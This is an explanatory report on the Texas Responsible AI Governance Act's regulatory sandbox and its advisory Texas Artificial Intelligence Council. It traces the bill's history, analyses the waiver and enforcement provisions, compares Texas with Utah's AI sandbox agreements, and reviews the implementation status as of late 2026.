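# The Texas AI regulatory sandbox and the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council

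## What did Texas set up, and why?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, or "the Act") took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly forbids certain uses of artificial intelligence, but it also provides for a new testing program and a new advisory council. In the program, companies may test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives some of its laws for them. The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven members and no binding authority. The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's central technology agency, is to run the program and support the council. In August 2026 DIR's director said that appointments to the council were still pending, and there was no public sign that the program had opened.

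A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time, under supervision, while the state waives certain legal requirements. For example, a company whose system does work that requires a Texas license must normally get the license or stay out of the market. In a sandbox, it could serve some customers for a while without one, and in return it would report to the state on the test. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the enrolled text of the Act, defines the Texas version as a program that lets a person test an AI system "for a limited time and on a limited basis" without a state license or registration.

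DIR is a slightly odd host for the sandbox because it mainly deals with the government's own technology. Each state agency gives DIR an inventory of its servers and cloud services, the names of the vendors that run them, and information about its security program. Under the Act, agencies must now also give DIR an evaluation of the AI systems they use or are considering. DIR doesn't license doctors or lenders, so the Act also gives a say to the regulators that do.

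### From House Bill 1709 to House Bill 149

Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wrote every version of the bill. He had led the passage of a 2023 law that created an earlier, separate AI advisory council, which studied the government's own use of AI. Pluribus News reported that in 2024 he sent stakeholders a 41-page draft that already contained a sandbox. He said that exempting AI models being tested would help keep Texas "a friendly environment for innovation."

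Capriglione filed House Bill 1709 on 23 December 2024. Two weeks later, the Bloomberg Government opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) opposed the bill, saying it would impose the strictest state-level restrictions in the country. Fortune (2025) suggested the bill could lead to another fight like the one over California's vetoed AI bill, though it noted that the Texas bill dealt largely with discrimination and the California bill with catastrophic risks.

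The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* was a broad bill centered on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about things like a person's job, housing, insurance or medical care. Developers of these systems would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and give each business customer a written report on the system's limits and known risks. Businesses using the systems would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. Consumers could have appealed harmful decisions and demanded an explanation. Small businesses would have been exempt.

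In that bill, the sandbox exempted participants from the bill's own duties, but not its bans, while they researched, trained or tested a system before deployment. How much the exemption helped them depended on how heavy those duties were.

Capriglione introduced House Bill 149 on 14 March 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The new bill dropped the first bill's high-risk category and most of its duties, including the impact assessments. *Lone Star AI*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, attributes these cuts to feedback on the first bill and to the Trump administration's push for innovation and looser regulation.

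This left the sandbox with little to offer. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as introduced, kept the old exemption almost word for word, but the bill now gave private companies hardly any duties to be exempt from. Both early versions also referred to relief from "certain regulatory requirements" without saying which ones or how the relief would work.

The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency rebuilt the program around other state laws, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* lists its changes. Participants would get "legal protection" and limited access to the market without a license. The attorney general and state agencies could not punish them for breaking a waived law during the test. The committee also moved responsibility for applications from the council to DIR and ruled out waivers of the bill's own bans. That last change was needed because a garbled sentence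 in the introduced bill could be read as shielding participants from all penalties.

The House passed the bill on 23 April 2025 by 146 votes to 3. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of 30 April records that this version required a company to get approval only from DIR and gave the council ten members. The Senate committee's substitute, also printed as the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, cut the council to seven members and had it receive DIR's reports instead of monitoring the sandbox. It also required approval from any "applicable agency", meaning a state regulator that DIR determines would regulate the participant outside the sandbox. This is probably the most important of the Senate's changes for companies, because the regulator whose license a company hopes to do without now has to agree.

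Senators also amended the bill on the floor to excuse a state agency from any duty under the Act in a fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for that duty. The agency may still act if it has other funds. This funding condition applies to DIR's duty to create the sandbox.

The Senate passed the amended bill on 23 May by 31 votes to 0, and the House accepted the changes on 30 May by 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with federal money at stake for states that ignored it. In a message attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott gave uncertainty about the federal outcome as his reason for signing and told agencies to protect federal funding if the moratorium passed. The U.S. Senate later removed the moratorium from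 the federal bill, as Texas Scorecard reported.

The table sets the three main versions side by side.

| | House Bill 1709 | House Bill 149 as introduced | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives or approves applications | The council receives them | The council receives them | DIR and any applicable agency must approve |
| Assessment the applicant must supply | "Risk assessment" | "Benefit assessment" | "Benefit assessment" |
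| Main relief for participants | Exemption from the bill's many duties, except its bans | The same exemption, with few duties left | Waiver of other state laws, and no punishment for breaching them |
| Length of a test | 36 months, longer for good cause | The same | The same |
| Council's size | Ten, including two nonvoting legislators | The same | Seven members of the public |
| Council's administrative home | Governor's office | DIR | DIR |
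| Council's output | Rules and advisory opinions | Reports, nothing binding | Reports, nothing binding |

As the legislation developed, the sandbox grew broader while the council lost powers. The sandbox was first an exemption from a single bill, but the final version lets participants bypass licensing law in general, at least on paper. The council was originally going to write standards for ethical AI development. It lost that power first, and then its role in admitting participants to the sandbox. Some published summaries miss these changes. AGORA's describes the council as a body set up to regulate AI, which the enrolled text rules out.

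### The reasons given

Capriglione mostly defended the Act by emphasizing its restraint. In *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he contrasted it with Colorado's law, which regulates high-risk uses of AI. He said the Texas law aims to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. He also thought states had acted too late on consumer privacy and wanted some basic guardrails in place this time. He mentioned listening to industry and said, "We didn't want to be overburdensome." He told Texas Scorecard that the Act focuses on outcomes and avoids "over-regulating the technical inputs" of AI.

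Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that the legislature may have scaled the law back partly to placate federal lawmakers and avoid a complete moratorium. The timing makes this a less likely reason for the main cut, the removal of the high-risk duties. Those duties were already gone when Capriglione filed House Bill 149, and he said that most of the work, and the filing, came before Congress floated the moratorium. Brown's theory could still explain some of what the Senate did in May.

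The bill's official purpose, according to the House committee's analysis, was to protect the public while encouraging "safe advancement". It would create a sandbox for testing innovative systems and a council "to support innovation and oversee compliance". The analysis cites a select committee's view that Texas could set standards for responsible AI, and testimony that unchecked systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions".

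These reasons only loosely justify what passed. The witnesses worried about inadvertent harm, but nearly all the Act's bans on private companies require intent. The council cannot force anyone to comply. The statement of purpose does not name any Texas law that had kept a company from testing an AI product. Such laws may well exist, but the case for the sandbox rested on a general belief that licensing rules are an obstacle.

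### What the Act itself forbids

The disclosure duties and bans are in chapter 552, subchapter B, of the Business and Commerce Code, and cannot be waived for sandbox participants. A government agency must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is obvious, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. Nobody may develop or deploy a system in a way that intentionally aims to incite self-harm, violence or crime, with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the U.S. Constitution, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class such as race or religion. A disparate impact (a worse result for one group) does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The discrimination ban does not cover insurers already subject to their own anti-discrimination statutes, and federally insured banks satisfy it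 by obeying banking law. The Act also bans systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and chatbots intentionally made to engage in sexual conversation while posing as a child. Government bodies also may not use AI for social scoring that leads to unfair treatment or infringes rights, or to identify people from biometric data or scraped images without consent where this would infringe their rights. A breach of the state's existing biometric privacy statute, which does bind businesses, also counts as a breach of these rules.

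### Who enforces it

Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, apart from a small role for licensing agencies. Private citizens cannot sue under it, but they can complain through a web page that the Act requires the attorney general to post by 1 September 2026. A complaint allows the attorney general to demand information from the company, such as what the system is for, what kind of data went into it, and how the company monitors it.

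If the attorney general concludes that someone has broken the rules, the attorney general sends them a written notice naming the provisions at issue. The recipient then has 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and make any necessary changes to internal policies. Anyone who does this and confirms it in writing avoids a lawsuit. House Bill 1709 had allowed 30 days.

For those who do not, the court sets a civil penalty within these ranges:

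- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking the written statement that the problem was fixed
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it considers incurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues

These penalties could add up because they apply per violation. Capriglione gave the IAPP the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies coverage to 5,000 homeowners. The insurer might be liable for each denial, which would total $50 million even at the lowest rate for a single violation. But the example fits the Act poorly, because the discrimination ban exempts insurers and intent must be proved.

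The law also presumes that defendants used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. They are not liable when somebody else misuses their system, or when they discover the violation themselves through testing or user feedback. House Bill 149 as introduced limited the discovery defense to defendants who also cured the violation, but the enrolled version dropped that condition. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a company doing purely internal testing faces little risk under this chapter, with or without a sandbox.

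The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated that the whole bill would cost about $24.9 million over two years, including more than $15 million for the attorney general's office. In the note, the office said enforcement would require twelve more staff and $4 million a year for outside experts.

A licensing agency may suspend or revoke the license of someone who breaks the subchapter B rules, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after the person is found in violation in the attorney general's case and the attorney general recommends further action. House Bill 1709 would have let an agency act without waiting for either.

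## How would a company enter the sandbox, and what would it be excused from?

Chapter 553 of the Business and Commerce Code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), sets out the terms of the sandbox in only about a thousand words. It is fairly clear about what a company must provide but much vaguer about what the company gets in return.

### Getting approval

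Before it starts testing, a company needs approval from DIR and from every applicable agency, meaning each state agency that would normally regulate it. A product that spans two licensed fields might need approval from two agencies, and either could block it. If no agency licenses the kind of work the system does, DIR's approval seems to be enough.

Applications go to DIR, although summaries based on earlier drafts of the bill may still name the council.

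DIR must adopt a rule prescribing the application form, which has to ask for four things:

- a detailed description of the system and its intended use
- a "benefit assessment" that addresses potential impacts on consumers, privacy and public safety
- a plan for mitigating any bad consequences during the test
- proof that the applicant complies with any applicable federal AI laws and regulations

The benefit assessment must cover potential impacts on privacy and public safety, which are mostly risks, so an applicant who wrote only about benefits would probably fail to meet the requirement. The federal compliance requirement is harder to prepare for, because the chapter does not define a federal AI law or specify what would prove compliance. Some of the federal rules that matter most to an AI product, such as those on medical devices, also cover products without AI, but a cautious applicant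 would address them anyway.

### During the test

DIR may extend a test beyond 36 months if it finds good cause. The extension provision mentions only DIR, so an agency that agreed to a three-year test might have no say in whether it continues for a fourth year.

One provision describes the program as a place for research, training, testing and "other pre-deployment activities". Another lets participants "test and deploy" their systems, and the program offers "limited access to the market". Together, these provisions must allow participants to serve real customers. The chapter doesn't specify how many customers "limited" access allows.

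Every quarter, the participant must report to DIR on how well the system performs, how the participant is mitigating risks, and what feedback it has received from consumers and other affected people who are using the system. That wording leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. The participant also has no duty to report serious incidents quickly. If a system injured someone early in a quarter, DIR might not hear about it from the company for almost three months, unless DIR had made faster reporting a condition of approval.

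DIR must keep participants' trade secrets, intellectual property and other sensitive information confidential. The chapter puts this duty only on DIR, but DIR must oversee participants jointly with the applicable agencies and will presumably share information with them. A company with valuable secrets would want to settle how those agencies will protect them before applying.

An applicable agency or the council may recommend that DIR remove a participant, on any of three grounds:

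- the system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare
- it violates a federal law or regulation
- it violates a state law or regulation that the state has not waived

The agency therefore has a veto when the company applies but can only make recommendations once the test has begun. The chapter does not require DIR to act on a recommendation or to give the company a hearing first. It also does not expressly let DIR remove a participant on its own initiative, though its power to run the program probably includes this.

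DIR must report to the legislature each year on the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and any changes in the law it recommends.

### What the waiver covers

During the test, a participant may operate without the state license, registration or other authorization that its work would normally require. The attorney general may not "file or pursue charges" over a breach of a waived law, and state agencies may not take punitive action over one, including fines and the suspension or revocation of a license. The sandbox could therefore be useful to companies that already have a license. For example, a licensed lender could test a system that its regulator's rules would otherwise forbid, without risking its existing business.

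The protection applies only to breaches that occur during the testing period, and it has several other limits.

The Act's own bans and disclosure duties, set out in Subchapter B, still apply in full. Those rules include the state's biometric privacy statute, so a waiver presumably cannot excuse a company from getting consent before it captures people's fingerprints or voiceprints for a commercial purpose.

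Federal law also still applies. Texas could not waive it in any case.

The sandbox chapter restrains the attorney general and state agencies but does not mention private plaintiffs, so a customer injured by the system could presumably still sue the company for negligence. The Act's bar on private lawsuits is in chapter 552 and does not extend to the sandbox chapter. A company might cite the state's waiver of a licensing rule in its defense, but that would be a weak answer to a claim that its product was unsafe.

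The chapter also doesn't mention local prosecutors, which could matter where working without a license is a crime as well as a regulatory offense. A participant charged by a district attorney could argue that the state had waived the law in question. That defense might well succeed, but the chapter expressly bars only the attorney general from bringing charges, so the company might have to make its argument in court.

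### How much is the waiver worth?

The waiver does very little for a company that is still testing its system internally, because section 552.105(f) of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* already rules out civil penalties over undeployed systems. The attorney general could still seek an injunction against an undeployed system that broke the Act's bans, but the sandbox doesn't protect against that either.

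A participant probably loses the protection of section 552.105(f) once it offers its system to customers, although the Act does not define deployment. A live test in the sandbox would then carry the same risk of penalties under the Act as an ordinary product launch, with the same 60 days to fix a violation.

So the main benefit is relief from other state laws, especially licensing requirements. This could greatly help a company whose product does work that Texas reserves for license holders, especially if the license was designed for human professionals and software has no way to qualify. A company that is unsure whether it needs a license might also accept some quarterly paperwork in exchange for certainty. But a company selling an AI coding assistant, for example, would take on the paperwork for little benefit.

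### Which laws, and who decides?

The chapter repeatedly refers to laws "waived under this chapter", but no provision gives anyone the power to waive a law or explains how to do it.

On a narrow reading, approval lifts only the licensing requirements. This fits the chapter's definition of the program, which mentions only licenses and registrations. On a broad reading, DIR and the applicable agencies could waive any state law related to the test except the Subchapter B rules. The waived laws might include the state's consumer privacy law.

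The broad reading has some support in the text, which refers to waiving "certain laws and regulations related to the testing". The legislature also protected the Subchapter B rules from waiver. That would have been unnecessary if the waiver covered only licensing, because those rules do not require anyone to get a license. But it would be surprising for the legislature to let a technology agency suspend privacy law without saying so more plainly. A company should probably assume that it is excused from licensing rules and get any further exemption in writing.

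DIR could clarify some of this by rule, but according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the Senate committee's version, only the section on applications expressly grants rulemaking power. The application form could instead require applicants to list each law they want waived, so that DIR and the agencies could approve or refuse each one.

### How Utah handles the same questions

Utah already runs an AI sandbox under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which the state amended in 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, with each company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the company's field must also sign, so Utah, like Texas, requires two approvals. The table compares the two states' statutes.

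| | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Laws the state can waive | Licensing, and possibly others, but never the Subchapter B rules | Those the agreement names |
| Who decides on the waiver | Unstated, presumably DIR and the applicable agencies | The office and the head of the relevant agency |
| Criteria for approval | None, though the program is for "innovative" systems | Five, including expertise, sufficient money and a potential consumer benefit that may outweigh the risks |
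| Deadline for deciding an application | None | None |
| Appeal against refusal or removal | None | None, and the office may end an agreement at any time for any reason |
| Initial length | Up to 36 months | Up to 12 months |
| Extensions | For good cause, with no cap | Up to two, of 12 months each |
| Notice to consumers | No requirement specific to the sandbox | The agreement must specify any required disclosures |
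| Audits by the state | No requirement | Regular |

A company could spend 36 months in either program, but in Utah the office would have to agree twice to let it continue. The Texas arrangement is better for a company that needs to plan ahead or reassure investors, but worse for a regulator that changes its mind after six months.

The Utah statute leaves some of the same gaps as the Texas one, and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy fills many of them through its contracts. In October 2026 the office published its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health and has a tool for diagnosing and treating mild acne. The company may not sell users' data. It must show the office its terms of service before launch, and those terms may not disclaim liability for harm from the tool's outputs. Users who suffer physical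 harm and all state bodies other than the licensing division that signed the agreement keep their remedies under any law that the agreement does not waive.

Utah also relaxes its supervision in stages. In the acne pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two Utah-licensed physicians must initially approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once the physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time. The tool must also have stopped correctly, over hundreds of cases, whenever it was not allowed to treat a patient. Companies in pilots of this type must report severe adverse events within 24 hours, which pauses any autonomous treatment. Chapter 553 doesn't require anything like this, though DIR and the agencies could perhaps require similar conditions before approving a test.

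The relief can also be much narrower than a full waiver. Utah's first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for schools to offer teenagers. The app was not supposed to provide therapy, and according to Digital Policy Alert, the company got 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into conversations that legally require a therapist's license.

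By October 2026 Utah had signed agreements with at least seven companies. The National Law Review lists ElizaChat and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions, as the first two. The office's page names Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that three new pilots won approval that month. The total could be higher, because KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) also mentions contracts with two hospital systems, though they may have signed up as evaluators. Some of the early agreements may have expired, so fewer tests may be running.

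All seven companies work in health or wellness, although the Utah program is open to any field. The office says this is because the state regulates clinical care unusually heavily and wrote the rules before these tools existed. If that is right, Texas will probably get many of its applications from health companies too, and its health licensing agencies may matter more to the program than DIR does.

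Utah's experience also suggests that those agencies would have objections. The state's medical board raised concerns about how the office supervises the prescribing pilots, and now has a working group that reviews proposals. On 24 November 2026, the office posted a draft bill on clinical AI based on what it had learned, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft separates systems that act only after a clinician decides, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that treat patients without meaningful review.

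### A hypothetical example

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms, tells them what is probably wrong and advises them whether to see a doctor. Suppose also that offering it in Texas with no clinician involved would require a health license the company doesn't have.

If the program were open, the company would apply to DIR, which would identify the agency that issues the license, and both would have to approve the application. The benefit assessment would need to cover the chance that the chatbot mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and how the company handles people's medical details. The mitigation plan might send anyone who reports chest pain straight to emergency care. For the federal item, the company would at least want to explain whether its product counts as a medical device under federal law.

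A test that began on 1 April 2027 could run for 36 months, until 31 March 2030, and the company would send 12 quarterly reports to DIR over that period. Throughout the test, the company would have to obey federal law, the Subchapter B rules and every state law that the waiver did not cover.

The company might not have to tell patients they were dealing with an AI. The Act requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI, but it defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides. The sandbox would let this company operate with no such individual. The company could therefore argue that the duty does not apply to it, although the duty also mentions "treatment", which the Act does not define. The legislature surely did not intend this result, and DIR could avoid it by requiring disclosure as a condition of approval.

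Suppose the chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion, and he has a heart attack. The licensing agency could not fine the company for unlicensed practice, and the attorney general could not bring charges for it. The man could probably still sue. The agency could recommend removing the company from the program as an undue risk to public safety, and DIR would decide.

Even if nothing goes wrong, the company has to plan for the end of the test in April 2030, when it would need a license, an extension or a change in the law. If only human professionals can hold the license, the company might have to put a clinician in charge of the chatbot or withdraw it. DIR could recommend a new kind of license in its annual report, but the Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. The last regular session before the test ends would begin in January 2029, when the company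 would have filed about seven of its 12 reports.

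## What can the council do, and what can it not do?

Like DIR, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council can suggest changes to the law after a sandbox test. It can make recommendations about the sandbox and about AI in general, and it can train government staff, but it can do little else.

### Members and staff

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, chapter 554 of the Business and Commerce Code, provides for a council of seven members of the public. The governor appoints three, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker of the house two. Members serve staggered four-year terms, so three or four seats come up every two years. The governor chooses one member as chair, and the members elect a vice chair.

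Members must live in Texas and know about at least one of seven fields:

- AI systems
- keeping data private and secure
- ethical questions in technology or law
- regulation and public policy
- managing the risks of AI
- making government more efficient
- anticompetitive practices and market fairness

Each member needs to qualify in only one field, so the council could lawfully have no member who understands the technology. Chapter 554 also doesn't stop AI companies' employees from serving, even though the council is supposed to look into those companies' influence. The council can set up an advisory board of outside experts to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it may hire an executive director and other staff.

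DIR provides administrative support to the council. The two must sign a memorandum of understanding that covers the support the council needs and the reimbursement of DIR's expenses. The reimbursement requirement suggests the legislature expected the council to have some money, but chapter 554 doesn't provide any. The chapter also sets no deadline for appointing members, signing the memorandum or holding a first meeting.

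### Does the council expire?

The council probably has no expiry date. Chapter 554 does not set one. The Texas Legislative Council's *New, Renamed, and Abolished State Governmental Entities* (2025) lists expiry dates for new state bodies when their legislation sets them, and it lists none for the council. It does list a 2035 expiry date for a nuclear energy office created in the same session, unless the legislature renews it.

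The Texas Sunset Act provides for reviews of whether state agencies are still needed. The Texas Legislature's *Sunset Law* defines a "state agency" as a body that another law has expressly made subject to these reviews, and chapter 554 doesn't make the council subject to them. But TRAIGA did add a question to the reviews about how each agency uses AI and oversees its use by others.

A more general expiry rule probably doesn't cover the council. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't Code Section 2110.008*, an agency's advisory committee lapses on its fourth anniversary unless the agency sets another date. If the rule applied, the council would lapse on 1 January 2030. But the definition in CounselStack's *Texas Statutes* limits the rule to bodies whose primary function is advising an executive-branch agency, and the council advises the legislature at least as much. As attorney general, Greg Abbott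 concluded in *GA-0889* that a Medicaid fraud task force fell outside the rule because it had no single primary function, which is probably true of the council too.

### What the council is for

Chapter 554 lists eleven purposes, which fall into roughly five groups:

- **Advice to the legislature:** The council is to offer guidance on the ethical and legal use of AI, and recommend changes to the criminal code and the product liability statute.
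- **Obstacles to innovation:** It is to identify laws that hold back AI development, propose reforms, and publish a study of how the state currently regulates AI.
- **Government efficiency:** It is to look for ways that AI could improve state government and make recommendations to agencies.
- **The power of technology companies:** It is to evaluate regulatory capture (an industry gaining undue influence over its regulators) and burdens on smaller innovators, and to determine whether companies use AI to censor competitors or users.
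- **The sandbox:** It is to receive DIR's reports and recommend improvements.

Some of these aims go well beyond what the council can do. It is supposed to "ensure" that AI systems in Texas are ethical and do not harm public safety. The chapter's method for safety is to find problems and make recommendations to the legislature, but it includes no method for making AI ethical.

The council's inquiry into censorship is partly left over from a ban that the Texas Legislature dropped. As introduced, House Bill 149 would have forbidden online platforms to use AI to remove or demote users over their political speech. The legislature kept the inquiry in the final Act but weakened it by changing the council's task from "investigate and evaluate" companies' influence to only "evaluate" it.

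Chapter 554 gives the council no power to demand documents or testimony. If a small company complained that a larger rival's AI system was suppressing its listings, the council could write to the rival, but the rival could ignore the letter. The council would then have to rely on public information and what people volunteered, so it would probably struggle to find a censorship tool that a company wanted to hide.

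### What it must do and what it may do

The council's only substantive duty under chapter 554 is to run training programs on AI for state agencies and local governments.

Most of the council's reports are optional. It "may" report to the legislature on the use of AI in Texas, and it may issue reports on ethics, privacy and security, legal liability, and whether AI systems comply with state law. The legislature created the council partly to study AI regulation, so that study is presumably required, but it has no deadline.

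The training duty also overlaps with DIR's work. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a separate 2025 law on the government's use of AI, requires DIR to develop training materials for state and local employees and host training sessions across the state. Both laws require DIR to coordinate its AI work to save resources. The council might therefore do best to use DIR's materials instead of writing its own.

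### The council's part in the sandbox

DIR must create the sandbox "in consultation with the council", so it has to ask for the council's views but does not have to follow them. The council cannot give views until it has members, so the pending appointments could delay the sandbox if DIR reads this requirement strictly.

It is unclear how much the council would learn about the tests. Under the Act as passed, participants report to DIR and DIR reports to the legislature, but the sandbox chapter does not require DIR to send the council anything. Since receiving DIR's reports is one of the council's purposes, DIR presumably has to share something, but it could argue that its duty to protect trade secrets prevents it from sharing much. The introduced bill required the council itself to keep the sandbox's secrets, which implies it would have seen them.

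The council may also recommend that DIR remove a participant on safety or legal grounds. Chapter 553 grants this power, but section 554.103, read literally, takes it away by forbidding the council to exercise any power that chapter 554 does not grant. A court would probably let the council make the recommendation anyway, because the legislature passed both provisions in the same bill and is unlikely to have wanted one of them to have no effect. The conflict may never matter much, since DIR decides whether to remove a participant.

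### Is this oversight?

Section 554.103 sets three limits. The council may not:

- adopt rules or issue guidance that binds anyone
- interfere with or override the operation of a state agency
- perform a duty or exercise a power that chapter 554 does not grant

The introduced bill attempted something like the third limit, but its sentence broke off after "The council's duties are limited to providing evaluations".

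The first limit still lets the council give nonbinding advice. For example, the council could publish a report on how it thinks the Act's discrimination ban applies to hiring software. Lawyers might cite the report, but companies could disregard it and courts could disagree with it. The bill as introduced was stricter and barred the council from issuing anything that people might construe as guidance.

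The second limit prevents the council from overruling DIR and the licensing agencies. If the council thought DIR was wrong to admit a company to the sandbox, it could tell DIR and the legislature, but it could not reverse the decision. It also could not make a licensing agency approve a company that the agency had turned down.

People still often describe the council as an oversight body. The statement of intent in the Texas Legislature's bill analysis does so, and NY1 (2025) called it a "dedicated AI oversight council".

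The council is an overseer only in a weak sense because, unlike most overseers, it cannot inspect what it oversees or require answers. It may report that AI systems are breaking state law, but it cannot order anyone to stop, and its reports don't start an official investigation. The Act lets the attorney general demand information from a company after a consumer complaint, but not on the basis of a council finding alone. The attorney general could still act on a council report under other laws.

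### Objections to the council

The most detailed criticism comes from Texas Policy Research, a group that judges bills by limited-government principles. Its paper *HB 149* recommended a vote against the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The group conceded that the council had no formal rulemaking power, but worried about "mission creep," because a body that evaluates ethics, civil liberties and markets could gradually expand the state's role in regulating AI. It also thought that a vague ethics mandate could let politics influence the council.

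The group wanted a full Sunset review of the council by 2030, a cap on its staff, and a budget limit of perhaps 2–4% of DIR's total. The introduced bill had a 4% limit. The group also wanted lawmakers to remove the open-ended duties to evaluate the "ethics" or "influence" of AI systems. The final Act includes none of these changes.

Supporters mostly defended the bill as a whole. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, praised the bill's focus on "real harms". Capriglione told NY1 that the bill was a "delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. Neither comment addresses the objections to the council.

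Under section 554.103, the council cannot give itself new powers, so it could become a regulator only if the legislature passed another law. Some of its purposes should appeal to its critics, because it is supposed to find laws that impede innovation and look for unfair burdens on small companies.

The council's lack of binding power addresses the fear that it will start regulating by itself, but not the worry about politics. Three elected officials choose all the members, and a council that wanted to embarrass a particular company could still write a critical report about its "ethics". The case for a review date is also fairly strong, because without one the legislature would have to notice that the council was useless and pass a law to abolish it.

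The objection about cost is weaker. Texas Policy Research's 2026 *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* attributes much of the bill's estimated cost to creating the council and expanding enforcement. But the group's earlier breakdown gives no separate figure for the council, and most of the money it lists is for the attorney general's office and for DIR's technology.

### Two bodies with similar names

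Texas has created two other AI advisory bodies that are easy to confuse with the council. Both deal with the government's own use of AI.

The first was the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, which the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* created in 2023. It reviewed state agencies' inventories of their automated decision systems and considered whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI. The law required officials to appoint its members by 1 October 2023, but the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) announced four appointments on 23 February 2024, a little over nine months before the council's report was due. The law abolished the council on 1 January 2025.

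Capriglione and Sen. Tan Parker co-chaired it, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation. Capriglione then wrote House Bill 149, which created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, and Parker wrote Senate Bill 1964, which created the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board. The board helps state agencies share resources and find uses for AI. It also recommends eliminating rules that restrict AI innovation, which overlaps with the council's work.

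| | Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council | Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board | Texas Artificial Intelligence Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | House Bill 2060 (2023) | Senate Bill 1964 (2025) | House Bill 149 (2025) |
| Members | Seven: two legislators, DIR's director or a designee, and four experts | Eight: six from state agencies and two from the public | Seven from the public |
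| Who appoints them | Governor, lieutenant governor and speaker | Governor or the governor's designee | Governor, lieutenant governor and speaker |
| Subject | State agencies' AI | State agencies' AI | AI in Texas generally, including private companies |
| Members' terms | No fixed length | Two years | Four years |
| End date | 1 January 2025 | None in the law | None in the law |

The board causes most of the confusion because it already has members. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) names them, including the chief information officers of four state agencies and executives from two technology companies, CGI and Snowflake. StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* correctly traced the board to Parker's bill but called it the state's "new AI oversight board". Strategic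 Partnerships wrongly reported that TRAIGA had created it.

The governor announced those eight appointments on 6 November 2025, almost two months before chapter 554 took effect. Six of the eight appointees are state officials, whereas every seat on the council is for a member of the public.

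## How far have the sandbox and the council been put in place?

Abbott filled the public-sector board about two months after its law took effect, but appointments to the council are taking much longer. In August 2026, more than seven months after the Act came into force, DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the agency's governing board that the council appointments were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no later appointments by the governor, the lieutenant governor or the speaker. The Act sets no deadline for them to appoint members.

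The TRAIGA sandbox seems to be no further along. The six agencies in the title of GovTech's article are using the separate public-sector sandbox, and the article mentions no applicants or opening date for the companies' program. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no DIR rule prescribing the application form. Companies can't formally apply until DIR adopts such a rule, so tests are very unlikely to have begun. The Act doesn't say when DIR's first annual report on the program is due, and the report would have little to cover without participants.

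### Can DIR start without the council?

The Act requires DIR to consult the council when creating the program, which DIR cannot do until the council has members. The Act does not repeat this requirement for the application form, which DIR prescribes by rule. DIR could therefore probably propose the form now and work out with the licensing agencies how they will handle applications, then show the whole design to the council once it has members.

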